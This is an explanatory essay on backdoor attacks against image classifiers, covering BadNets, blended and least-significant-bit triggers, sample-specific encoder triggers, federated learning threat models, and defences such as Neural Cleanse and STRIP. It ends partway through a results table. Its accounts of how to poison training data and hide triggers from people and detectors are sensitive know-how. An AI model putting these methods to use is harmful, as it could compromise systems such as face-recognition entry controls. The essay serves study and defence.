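# Invisible backdoor triggers in images, and whether federated learning makes hiding them unnecessary

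## Backdoor triggers and who can inspect what

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. On all other images the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have built backdoors into systems that read digits, traffic signs and faces, and since 2017 many of them have worked on making the trigger too faint for anyone to notice. Federated learning trains one model on data held by many parties, such as phones or hospitals, without the images leaving those parties. An attacker among them may therefore have nobody to hide the images from, at least during training. Whether a faint trigger is still useful depends on who can inspect what, and when.

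### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a picture as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, such as each of the ten digits if the task is to read handwritten digits. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training starts with a set of correctly labeled pictures. For each picture, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the label and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to shift each weight to reduce the loss, and uses it to adjust the weights. The program repeats this many times over the whole set. The developer then measures the model's accuracy on pictures not used in training.

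Nothing in this procedure checks that the model has learned the regularities the developer intended. If every picture with a white square in the corner is labeled 7, then "white square means 7" lowers the loss just as well as a fact about the shape of sevens, and the model will learn it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) turned this into an attack. The attacker picks a target label, say 7, stamps the trigger on some training images of other digits, relabels them as 7, and mixes these poisoned images in with the rest. Anyone who trains on the mixture in the ordinary way gets a backdoored model.

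The white square has become the textbook version of the attack. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, describe it as three pixels by three in the lower right corner. Gu and colleagues themselves used a single bright pixel, a small bright pattern and, on traffic signs, stickers such as a yellow square. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) gives the stamping operation as a formula:

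poisoned image = x × (1 − m) + p × m

Here x is the clean image, p is the white square, and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The square replaces the part of the image inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) calls this kind of attack dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changes the label too. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the picture but keeps the correct label. The wrong label can itself give away a dirty-label image, since a 3 labeled as a 7 looks wrong with or without a square on it.

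Three numbers describe a backdoor attack. Suppose an attacker stamps and relabels 500 of the 10,000 digits in a training set. The poisoning rate, meaning the poisoned share of the training set, is then 5%. If the model correctly reads 990 of 1,000 new test digits, a hundred of each kind, its clean accuracy is 99%. To measure the attack success rate, the tester stamps the white square on test digits and counts how many the model calls a 7. This count has to exclude real sevens, because 7 is the correct answer for them. Including them would give a 10% success rate even to a model that had no backdoor and read every digit correctly. If the model calls 891 of the remaining 900 digits a 7, the attack success rate is 99%. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks on federated learning, defines the rate over images from classes other than the attacker's target. The definition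 in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) does not state this exclusion.

The results of Gu and colleagues show why testing accuracy on clean images is a poor safeguard. On digits, they used the single bright pixel to try all ninety pairings of a true class with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an ordinary model, while the backdoored models gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered digits. On American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a sticky note made the model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer who checked only the average would have found almost nothing wrong.

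### Who is supposed to miss the trigger

Hidden triggers are often described as unnoticeable to both people and machines. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) write that theirs "can fool both DNN [deep neural network] models and human inspection". The trigger cannot be undetectable to vision models in general, although a quick reading of the quotation suggests that it is.

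A backdoored model might label a handwritten 3 correctly but label the same image as a 7 when the trigger is added. Its internal values must differ somewhere between the pixels and the answer, or both images would get the same label. Li, Xue and their co-authors take this for granted. They want the network to keep identifying the trigger, and by "fool" they mean that it then gives the wrong label. The victim model, which learns the backdoor, therefore recognises the trigger by definition. People can miss it, and so can detectors, which are separate tools for finding poisoned images or backdoored models.

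An invisible trigger is possible because a network computes with exact pixel values, including differences too small for the human eye to see. However, a faint pattern contrasts less with its surroundings, so it may be harder for the network to learn.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, keep the victim and the detector apart in a formula. On their account the attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible:

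errors on clean images + λ₁ × failures of the trigger + λ₂ × detections of poisoned images

The middle term concerns the victim model, and the last concerns any person or machine that might spot the image. λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the attacker cares about each. The formula describes BadNets when λ₂ is zero, since that attacker does not mind who sees the square, and the invisible attacks when λ₂ is very large. Much of the disagreement about federated learning is about whether λ₂ can return to zero when only the attacker holds the poisoned training images.

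A backdoor can show in the model as well as in the image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) distinguishes input space (the images), feature space (the model's internal representations of them) and parameter space (the model's weights). Gu and colleagues found traces in the last two. Their digit model had first-layer filters (small groups of weights) dedicated to the trigger, and their traffic-sign model had neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. Making the trigger fainter in the image does not by itself remove such traces.

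### Blending a faint pattern into the picture

Concern about visible triggers dates back to 2017, the year of BadNets. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) imagined an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. The insider does not know the model, cannot see the rest of the training set and can slip in only a few pictures. Others on the team may look at those pictures, so Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that even a person examining them would find hard to notice. A reviewer who noticed something odd might throw the picture out, and a stranger who worked out the pattern could use the backdoor too. The survey by Li and colleagues credits Chen and colleagues with being the first to ask that a poisoned image look like its clean original.

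Where BadNets overwrites a patch, Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern into the whole photograph:

poisoned image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × photograph

The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a pixel with brightness 200 in the photograph and 100 in the pattern becomes 150. As α shrinks, the value moves back towards 200 and the pattern becomes harder to see. Blending uses the same formula as stamping, but the mask equals α everywhere instead of 1 in one corner. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise, and the noise stayed unnoticeable at a higher α than the cartoon did.

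Chen and colleagues found that attack success rises with α, so their attacker blends the pattern faintly into the training photographs, which the attacker's colleagues might inspect, and more strongly into the new inputs that the finished model classifies. In a collection of around 600,000 face images, 115 poisoned ones were enough for an attack success rate above 80% with a blended pattern. They also blended purple sunglasses faintly into the training faces and then showed the model faces with the sunglasses at full strength. This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images, roughly one in ten thousand. Gu and colleagues had remarked that their digit attack worked with only 10% of the training set poisoned.

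All of these photographs carried the target's label regardless of who they showed, so this is still dirty-label poisoning. Blending hides the pattern but not the wrong label.

### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning at Google for data that people would rather not upload, such as the photographs on their phones. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be a very large number of phones or a few organisations that each have a large dataset.

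Training goes in rounds. Say that ten clients take part in one. The server sends all ten the current global model. Each client trains it for a while on its own labelled pictures, in the ordinary way, and ends up with slightly different weights. It sends these back, or else the difference from the weights it received, which comes to the same thing because the server knows what it sent out. That message is the client's update. The server then combines the ten updates into one model, a step that goes by the name of aggregation. In the simplest version it averages every weight across the clients, in proportion to how many pictures each of them holds:

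new w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n₁₀/n) × w₁₀

Here w₁ is the value that client 1 returned for a given weight, n₁ is the number of pictures client 1 trained on, and n is the total number of pictures across all ten clients. If every client has 1,000 pictures, each counts for a tenth. If nine of them return 0.50 for some weight and the tenth returns 0.90, the new value is 0.54. If the tenth client had 3,000 pictures instead, it would count for a quarter and the new value would be 0.60. The server then sends the averaged model back to the clients, and the next round begins.

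Suppose the tenth client is the attacker and has 1,000 pictures, like every other client. It stamps the white square on 500 of them, relabels them as sevens and otherwise follows the rules. Poisoned images make up half of its own data but 5% of the federation's, so a poisoning rate for a federated attack is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the attacker's pictures or of everyone's. Averaging also dilutes the attacker's influence to a tenth, unless the attacker tampers with its update, as in the "model replacement" attack that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes. With or without tampering, the stamped pictures stay on the attacker's machine.

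### What each defender can see

Attackers can insert backdoors because few developers handle all the data and training themselves. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, notes that people often download unverified datasets or models, or outsource training to another company. The defender is a different party in each case and can inspect different things. A "yes" in the table means that the defender can inspect that item, whether or not anyone does so in practice.

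| Setting and defender | Training images | Labels | Single updates | Final weights | Use-time inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from third parties; the defender is the developer who trains on them | Yes | Yes | None exist: the developer runs the whole training | Yes | Yes, if the developer also runs the finished model |
| Training outsourced, or a model downloaded; the defender is the customer | No | No | No | Yes, unless the customer only has online access to the model | Yes |
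| Federated learning; the defender is the server's operator | No | No | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides them | Yes | Only if the operator also runs the finished model |

A developer who trains a model on other people's images can inspect more than any other defender. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes that this defender fully controls training but has no other images and doesn't know in advance what the backdoor is or whether the data are poisoned. *IU* (2026), which presents an invisible attack, also lets the defender monitor losses and gradients during training. Hiding the trigger has an obvious purpose against such a defender, although a few dozen poisoned images among hundreds of thousands might escape notice even with a fairly visible trigger.

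A customer may send a cloud company clean pictures, but the company can alter them before training, so the "no" in the table refers to the pictures actually used. The customer gets back a set of weights, which they can test on clean images and even modify. Gu and colleagues had this setting in mind, and it already hides the poisoned training images from the defender without federated learning. Li, Xue and their co-authors nevertheless designed invisible triggers for a malicious cloud company, because they worried that administrators who check the inputs to the running system would see the pattern.

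Federated learning is designed to keep clients' training images from the server. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which describes an attack on shared video surveillance, the server receives model updates but has no access to client data, correct labels or local training. A server may still keep a few clean images of its own and run each client's model on them, as *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) also warns that an update can sometimes reveal a training example, so the "no" under training images means that clients don't send their images, but a server might still be able to infer some of them.

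In each round, the server receives an update from every participating client. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposes a defence that examines these updates one at a time. This is possible only without secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the protocol makes the attacker's job easier, because the server can no longer pick out an odd update or trace it to its sender. The server can inspect the averaged weights with or without the protocol.

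The column for use-time inputs is the hardest to fill in. A model trained across phones may run on hundreds of millions of them, and the pictures it classifies there need not reach the server. Somebody else may still see the inputs, such as the phone's owner or a guard standing next to a camera. *FTA* (2023), which proposes a hidden trigger for federated attacks, concedes that the training images need no disguise, since only the client that holds them has access. It argues for a faint trigger because, at use time, a person may look at the picture that the model is about to classify. Chen and colleagues' insider has the opposite problem, and hides the sunglasses in the training set but wears them openly at the door.

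## The case for hiding the trigger: changes to the lowest bits and small added noise

Li, Xue and colleagues open their paper with the example of a cloud company that trains a face-recognition model for a customer's front door. The company could secretly teach the model to admit anyone who wears a black hat or yellow-rimmed glasses. The attacker risks discovery once the model is in use, because the customer's administrators may check the incoming pictures. If they notice a strange pattern, the customer may audit the model, repair it or leave the provider.

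Li and colleagues also argue that hiding the trigger helps when a defender can inspect the training set, because people would struggle to see anything wrong with the poisoned images and would find it laborious to go through so many. Having so many images to check would also make visible triggers harder to find.

The front door is an odd example for these triggers. A person can wear a hat in front of the camera, but both methods change the pixel values of the digital image after the camera has taken it, which a person standing at the door can't do. The provider could, if it also hosts the running model, but then it could simply return the wrong name. These triggers make more sense for a system that accepts image files from users, because the sender controls every pixel.

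### A text string in the lowest bits

The first method comes from steganography, the craft of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture, text or recording. A computer stores each pixel of a colour image as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, and writes each number with eight binary digits, or bits. The leftmost bit is worth 128, and the rightmost, called the least significant bit, is worth 1. The value 138, for example, is 10001010 in binary (the paper misprints it as 10000110, which is 134), and changing the last bit from 0 to 1 gives 10001011, or 139. The human eye can hardly distinguish two shades that differ by one step in 255.

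Li and colleagues hide the word "Apple", repeated many times. The standard character code turns each letter into eight bits, so that a capital A becomes 01000001. A program then goes through the numbers in the image and replaces the last bit of each with the next bit of the message. About half the numbers should stay the same because their last bit already matches.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. The last bits of these numbers form the lowest bit plane, which can hold 3,072 bits of the message. The main trigger in the paper is "Apple" repeated a hundred times, which is 500 characters or 4,000 bits. The first 3,072 bits fill the lowest plane. The other 928 go into the second-lowest, where changing a bit shifts the number by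 2. A number whose two lowest bits are both replaced can change by up to 3.

Every poisoned image has the same bits in the same places, unlike images with the sample-specific triggers of later work. The lowest bits of an ordinary photograph look much like random noise, so a network can learn a string of bits that repeats in the same places across images, even though people can't see it.

A detector can learn it too. Replacing the lowest bits hides the trigger from people, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it disturbs the bits' natural distribution and "leaves traces detectable by software". They count this in the method's favour because neural networks are good at finding messages hidden in this way, so the victim model should be able to recognise the trigger.

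A longer string changes more bits, which makes the trigger easier for the network to learn but also makes the image less like the original. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5%, the network took 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to learn a 200-character trigger and 11 to learn a 600-character one. The shorter string has 1,600 bits and covers about half of the lowest bit plane, while the longer one has 4,800 and fills that plane plus more than half of the next, so the faster learning came partly from changing bits that have a larger effect on pixel values.

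### Whether the model learns the bits

Each of these backdoors ran from one source class to one target label. For example, the attacker might poison only pictures of cats and relabel them as trucks, so that the trained model calls a cat a truck when the trigger is present. Li and colleagues therefore count the poisoning rate within the source class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 4% gave an attack success rate of 96.6%. Each class has 5,000 training images, so 4% is 200 pictures, or 0.4% of the whole training set. The attack was harder on traffic signs, needing 22% of the source class to reach 95.1% on GTSRB, a German collection with 43 kinds of sign.

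Results on handwritten digits were uneven. Across all ninety pairings of a true digit with a false one, the least successful attack, meant to turn a 2 into a 6, worked only 68.2% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 99.5% in the original model to 96.2% in the worst backdoored one. The single bright pixel used by Gu and colleagues had reduced clean accuracy far less.

Li and colleagues compared their trigger with the two from BadNets on one pairing, a 4 that the model should read as a 7. With a tenth of the source class poisoned, the small visible pattern took 5 epochs to learn and the hidden string took 20. The single pixel took 80 epochs and needed half of the source class poisoned. All three reached an attack success rate of 98% or more. A hidden trigger can therefore be easier to learn than a visible one, if the visible one is as small as a single pixel.

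Their most informative experiment is a control on traffic signs. Dirty-label poisoning puts the label "speed limit" on some stop signs, and a model that trains on them might confuse the two signs without using the trigger. To check this, they also trained models on images with the wrong labels but no hidden string.

| Source class → target label | Attack success with the hidden string | Attack success with wrong labels only |
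|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Warning → stop | 98.9% | 2.1% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The wrong labels alone achieved almost nothing, so the network must have learned the bits. Li and colleagues conclude that networks can identify the small change "while not for humans". The claim about networks follows from the control, but no human took part, so the claim about humans is untested.

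### Noise designed to excite a neuron

A network doesn't associate the word "Apple" with any label until it trains on the poisoned images. The second method instead starts from something the network already responds to. It adapts the Trojaning attack, an earlier method that computes a trigger to activate particular neurons. The Trojaning attack's triggers were even more conspicuous than the white square.

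In a typical image classifier, the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it. Li and colleagues look for a neuron whose output carries a large weight in the score of the target label. They then start from random noise and adjust it step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

θ × ‖A(α) − c × A(α₀)‖₂ + λ × ‖α‖ₚ

Here α is the noise, α₀ is the random starting noise, and A gives the chosen neuron's output when the network receives the noise. The factor c sets how many times larger that output should become. If the output is 0.3 for the starting noise and c is 5, the first term reaches zero when the output is 1.5. The second term measures the size of the noise, and θ and λ set the weight of each term. The two terms conflict because raising the neuron's output tends to make the noise larger. When the search ends, the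 attacker adds the final noise to some training images of any class, gives them the target label and retrains the model on the altered and unaltered images together.

The small p stands for the norm, which is a way of measuring size, and the paper tries three. Suppose an image has only four pixels and the noise changes them by 3, 4, 0 and 0. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, here √(9 + 16) = 5. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, which is 2. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 4. A second pattern that changes all four pixels by 2.5 also has an L2 norm of 5, but its L0 norm is 4 and its L-infinity norm is 2.5.

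A penalty on the L0 norm therefore leads to triggers that change few pixels, though each may change a lot. A penalty on the L-infinity norm favours small changes to many pixels, because it limits the largest change to any pixel but not the number of pixels changed. The L2 penalty is larger for one large change than for several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the noise tends to be faint and spread over the whole image.

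At a poisoning rate of 5%, the L0 trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time, the L-infinity trigger 99.5% and the L2 trigger 96.4%, compared with 100% for the Trojaning attack's trigger. Networks also learned the L0 trigger fastest, passing 90% success within a few epochs, while the L2 trigger took more than ten. Li and colleagues remark that the L0 trigger's concentrated signal is also easier for human inspectors to notice. On CIFAR-10, the L2 trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time even with a noise norm below 5, but on traffic signs the norm had to exceed 9 before success passed 80%.

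### Similarity scores and human eyes

The evidence that people would miss these triggers consists of two scores computed from the original and poisoned images. The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) first aligns the images, in case one is slightly shifted or tilted, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure block by block and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how much the internal values of a neural network trained to classify photographs differ between the two images, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

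Li and colleagues report the scores for their two methods separately, but the second method looks less impressive when the scores are compared side by side.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: PASS | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | Traffic signs: PASS | Traffic signs: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, single pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 | 0.9909 | 0.0063 |
| BadNets, small pattern | 0.9714 | 0.0238 | 0.9695 | 0.0214 |
| Trojaning attack | 0.9610 | 0.0414 | 0.8920 | 0.0321 |
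| Text in the lowest bits | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 |
| Noise, L2 penalty | 0.9980 | 0.0156 | 0.9911 | 0.0062 |
| Noise, L0 penalty | 0.9908 | 0.0313 | 0.9614 | 0.0257 |
| Noise, L-infinity penalty | 0.9900 | 0.0295 | 0.8904 | 0.0286 |

The text string easily does best on both scores, and the noise triggers do much worse. By LPIPS, the L0 and L-infinity triggers change the image more than the BadNets pattern, the visible trigger that Li and colleagues set out to improve on. On traffic signs, the L-infinity trigger's PASS score is even slightly worse than that of the Trojaning attack, although Li and colleagues write that their triggers beat it on both scores. Only the L2 trigger could reasonably be called hard to see, and on CIFAR-10 it still changes the image more, by LPIPS, than a single bright pixel does.

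A good PASS score does not guarantee that people will miss the trigger either. PASS averages over the whole image, so one bright dot on a dark background barely lowers it, even though a person may see the dot at once. For example, the single-pixel trigger from BadNets scores 0.99.

Li and colleagues did not test their images on human viewers, but *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the bit trigger this way while evaluating a hidden trigger of its own. Thirty volunteers saw pairs of images, one clean and one poisoned, and had to pick the clean one. With the bit trigger, they chose wrongly 51.7% of the time on ImageNet's larger, more detailed photographs and 43.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 50%. They never chose wrongly with the BadNets trigger. The volunteers all knew about backdoor attacks and could compare the poisoned copy with the original, which an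 administrator would not have. The test therefore supports the claim well that people can't see the bit trigger, but it did not include the noise triggers.

Software can find the noise triggers, though. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector that examines how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. They trained it on clean images and on images altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, but not on the triggers it had to find. It caught at least 99.9% of the images with L2 or L0 triggers, both on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Their accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of the clean traffic signs. A rate of 12% would be a nuisance in practice, since most images a system receives are clean.

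### Searching the model for a shortcut

A customer who has no suspicious images can still examine the model. Li and colleagues tested their backdoors against a detector that does this, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse*. It needs the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images.

The method works because a backdoor is a shortcut. Making an ordinary model call every traffic sign a stop sign requires changing a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor with "stop" as its target label, stamping on the trigger is enough, and the trigger is usually small. Wang and colleagues therefore search, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model put more than 99% of the clean images into that class. The search uses the stamping formula with a mask and a pattern, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. It minimises the classification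 error plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers.

This gives one patch size per class, and the next step is to check whether any is suspiciously small. For example, if a model has five classes with patches of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 10 pixels, the median is 50. The distances from the median are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 40, and their median is 5. Multiplying this by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives about 7.4. Each distance divided by 7.4 is that class's anomaly index, which is 5.4 for the 10-pixel patch and 1.4 for the 60-pixel patch. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

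In their own tests, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for the clean versions. The patches the method recovered for the BadNets models were in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. However, in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the backdoored one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a backdoor, or find a pattern that works for a class that has no backdoor. For the class "airplane", one such pattern looked like an airplane.

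Li and colleagues first ran the method on traffic-sign models with their three noise triggers, which work on images of every class. It flagged the true target label each time. It flagged no other class for the L2 trigger, but also flagged one clean class for the L0 and L-infinity triggers and two for a visible white square. Making the trigger faint did not prevent detection, because the model had still learned a shortcut into one class from the poisoned images, and the search found that shortcut without using a poisoned image.

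They then limited each backdoor to a single source class, and the method flagged only wrong classes for both the bit trigger and the noise. The method searches for a patch that works on images from all the other classes, and a backdoor that works only on, say, stop signs does not provide one. This has little to do with invisibility, since a white square with the same restriction should cause the same difficulty. Li and colleagues also got past the method by planting backdoors for every class, so that none stood out, a weakness its inventors had already found.

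Wang and colleagues also foresaw the problem of the single source class. They propose searching separately for every pair of source and target classes, and this search found one such backdoor in a digit model. It takes much more computation, since a model with 43 classes needs 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. They suggest a way to reduce this but leave the detailed evaluation to later work.

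*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector based on the same idea and designed specifically for imperceptible triggers. For every pair of classes, it estimates the smallest change that moves most images from the first class into the second. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, reports a test of a pairwise detector on 25 CIFAR-10 models with imperceptible backdoors. The detector caught all 25 and correctly identified both the source and target classes in 23. The test did not use the triggers from Li and colleagues, but its results weaken any claim that a backdoor tied to one source class is safe from inspection of the model.

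### Resizing, cropping and compression

A trigger in the lowest bits works only if those bits reach the model intact, and many routine steps change them. Systems often resize or crop a picture before classifying it. Resizing computes new pixel values from several old ones, which scrambles the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the bit trigger survives changes to the image. On ImageNet photographs, its attack success rate was 97.3%, and mirroring the pictures made no difference. When they shrank the pictures and padded them back to size, success dropped to 11.1%, and after a rotation or a crop followed by resizing it was below 1%. Success fell this far even though they had also applied such changes to the training images to give each trigger a chance to become robust. An attacker using the bit trigger against a system that resizes its inputs would probably have to send files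 that already have the right dimensions.

On CIFAR-10, they found that the bit trigger succeeded only 14.9% of the time even when the triggered images were not altered further, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 96.6% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the string as random noise. Clean accuracy also fell, from 91.4% to 87.9%, as might be expected if the network was trained on thousands of wrong labels with no usable pattern to predict them. The two teams used different networks, and Li and colleagues retrained an existing model with a backdoor for one source class at a time. The rotated and cropped training images may also have contributed, although they did not stop the trigger from working on ImageNet. Whatever the cause, networks learn a trigger this faint less reliably than the original results suggest.

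Compression is likely to do similar damage. The JPEG format stores each small block of an image as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns, and saves space by rounding their strengths, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. The picture looks almost the same, but many pixel values change by a few steps, and a single step is enough to flip the last bit. Social networks usually compress uploaded pictures this way, and according to *Improving Dither Modulation based Robust Steganography by Overflow Suppression* (2021), this breaks traditional steganography.

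The direct tests of compression used other triggers. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained models on CIFAR-10 with a trigger made of random noise. It succeeded 100% of the time before they compressed the test images as JPEGs and 6.6% of the time afterward. The success rate of a visible logo with the word "TEST" fell only from 99.8% to 85.6%. On photographs of faces, the gap after compression was wider, with 11.5% for the noise and 96.1% for the logo.

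In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) looked at an earlier stage by compressing the whole dataset before training, as often happens when people store or share images. Three hidden triggers from later research, all effective on uncompressed images, then lost part or most of their effect on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 12.5% for one that alters the image's frequencies, 44.2% for one that reduces the number of colour shades and 77.6% for one that bends the image slightly. Li, Chen and Chen explain that many invisible triggers consist largely of fine detail. Compression discards such detail for much the same reason that people overlook it.

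The text string is finer than any of these, so it is unlikely to survive. Li and colleagues concede that added perturbations can break their triggers, and present this as an advantage against a detector that perturbs each input and checks whether the model's output stays the same. But it is a disadvantage for an attacker whose images are compressed during an ordinary upload. Some hidden triggers can survive compression. Xue and colleagues kept their existing triggers working by changing how the model is trained, and Li, Chen and Chen designed a new trigger to withstand it.

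## The case for hiding the trigger: a different pattern in every image

Li, Xue and colleagues hid their triggers from people, but every poisoned image still carried the same bits or the same noise. Another team, led by Yuezun Li, examined four kinds of defence and argued that each one relies on all poisoned images sharing a trigger. They then built an attack with sample-specific triggers, in which each image gets its own pattern, and presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021.

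In this threat model, the attacker supplies some of the training images but knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. Once the model is running, the attacker can only send it images. This attacker has much less power than a malicious cloud company but more reason to hide the trigger, because the developer has the poisoned images and can look at them.

### Four defences that rely on repetition

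Pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Li and colleagues suggest this works because a fixed trigger is simple enough for a few separate neurons to recognise. A trigger that changes from image to image may also involve neurons that the model needs for clean images.

Neural Cleanse uses trigger synthesis, which searches for one pattern that makes the model assign images from every other class to the same class. If each image needs its own pattern, there may be no single pattern to find.

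Other defences use saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. If the trigger is a white square, the maps mark the same corner of every triggered image, so a defender can find the trigger by comparing them. This works only if the trigger is compact as well as the same in every image, so noise spread over the whole picture could escape detection even if it never changed.

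The remaining defence checks each picture that reaches a running model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a model that answers 7 whenever a digit has a white square in the corner. To check an incoming 8, the defender blends it with other digits, such as a 5, a 3 and a 0, and runs the model on each blend. The answers vary with the digit blended in if the 8 is clean, but if it has the square, the model answers 7 every time, because the square is still present in each blend and works on any digit.

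Gao and colleagues measure this with entropy, which they compute from the model's probabilities for each blend:

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 1 when it is split evenly between two classes and about 3.3 when it is split evenly among ten. The defender averages it over, say, 100 blends and flags the picture if the average is unusually low. This average measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much its answer changes between blends, but blending a clean picture with others usually both makes the model unsure and changes its answer.

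The defender needs only clean pictures to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues chose a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of clean pictures. STRIP then missed none of the triggered CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with a white square. When the trigger was 90% transparent and almost invisible, STRIP missed 0.1% of the triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Making a shared trigger faint did not hide it from STRIP, which supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis.

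Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on triggers that work on any input. They doubt that an attacker would want any other kind. Someone willing to compute a separate change for each picture could use an adversarial example, which is a picture altered to mislead a model that has no backdoor, and would not need to tamper with the training. But Li and colleagues' attack has an advantage over adversarial examples, because the attacker prepares one program in advance that can then add a working trigger to any picture without access to the model.

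### An encoder that hides a string

The program, a neural network called an encoder, takes an image and a short string, such as the name or number of the target class, and returns a slightly altered image. The attacker trains it together with a second network, the decoder, which learns to recover the string from the altered image. The training penalises visible differences between the two images and mistakes in the recovered string, so the encoder learns to leave a trace that people have trouble seeing but the decoder can read.

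Li and colleagues took this design from StegaStamp, an existing steganography network. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* that StegaStamp's hidden messages can survive printing and photography. That process would destroy text hidden in the lowest bits.

After training, the attacker needs only the encoder. The string stays the same, but the encoder fits the noise to the content of each picture, so a dog and a bus get different patterns. The attacker gives the altered images the target label and passes them to the developer, who trains a classifier on them as usual. The classifier never receives the string or the decoder. It learns to link the trace to the target label, much as it would with a white square. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new picture through the same encoder, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Training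 the encoder and decoder on ImageNet photographs took seven and a half hours.

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if, for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ,

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ))

The function G turns a clean image x into a poisoned one, and T(G(x)) is the trigger in that image. Blending the same cartoon into every photograph does not qualify, because T(G(x)) is the cartoon every time.

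A white square with a little fresh random noise added for each image would meet the definition, yet the model could learn just the square. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a defence against such attacks, uses a stricter definition. A trigger made for one image must also fail to activate the backdoor when the attacker puts it on another.

### Results on objects and faces

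Li and colleagues tested the attack on object and face recognition. For objects, they used 200 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. For faces, they used 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 380 images per person, and trained on four-fifths of those images. They poisoned 10% of the training images in both cases.

| Attack | Objects: clean accuracy | Objects: attack success | Faces: clean accuracy | Faces: attack success |
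|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | – | 97.3% | – |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended square | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
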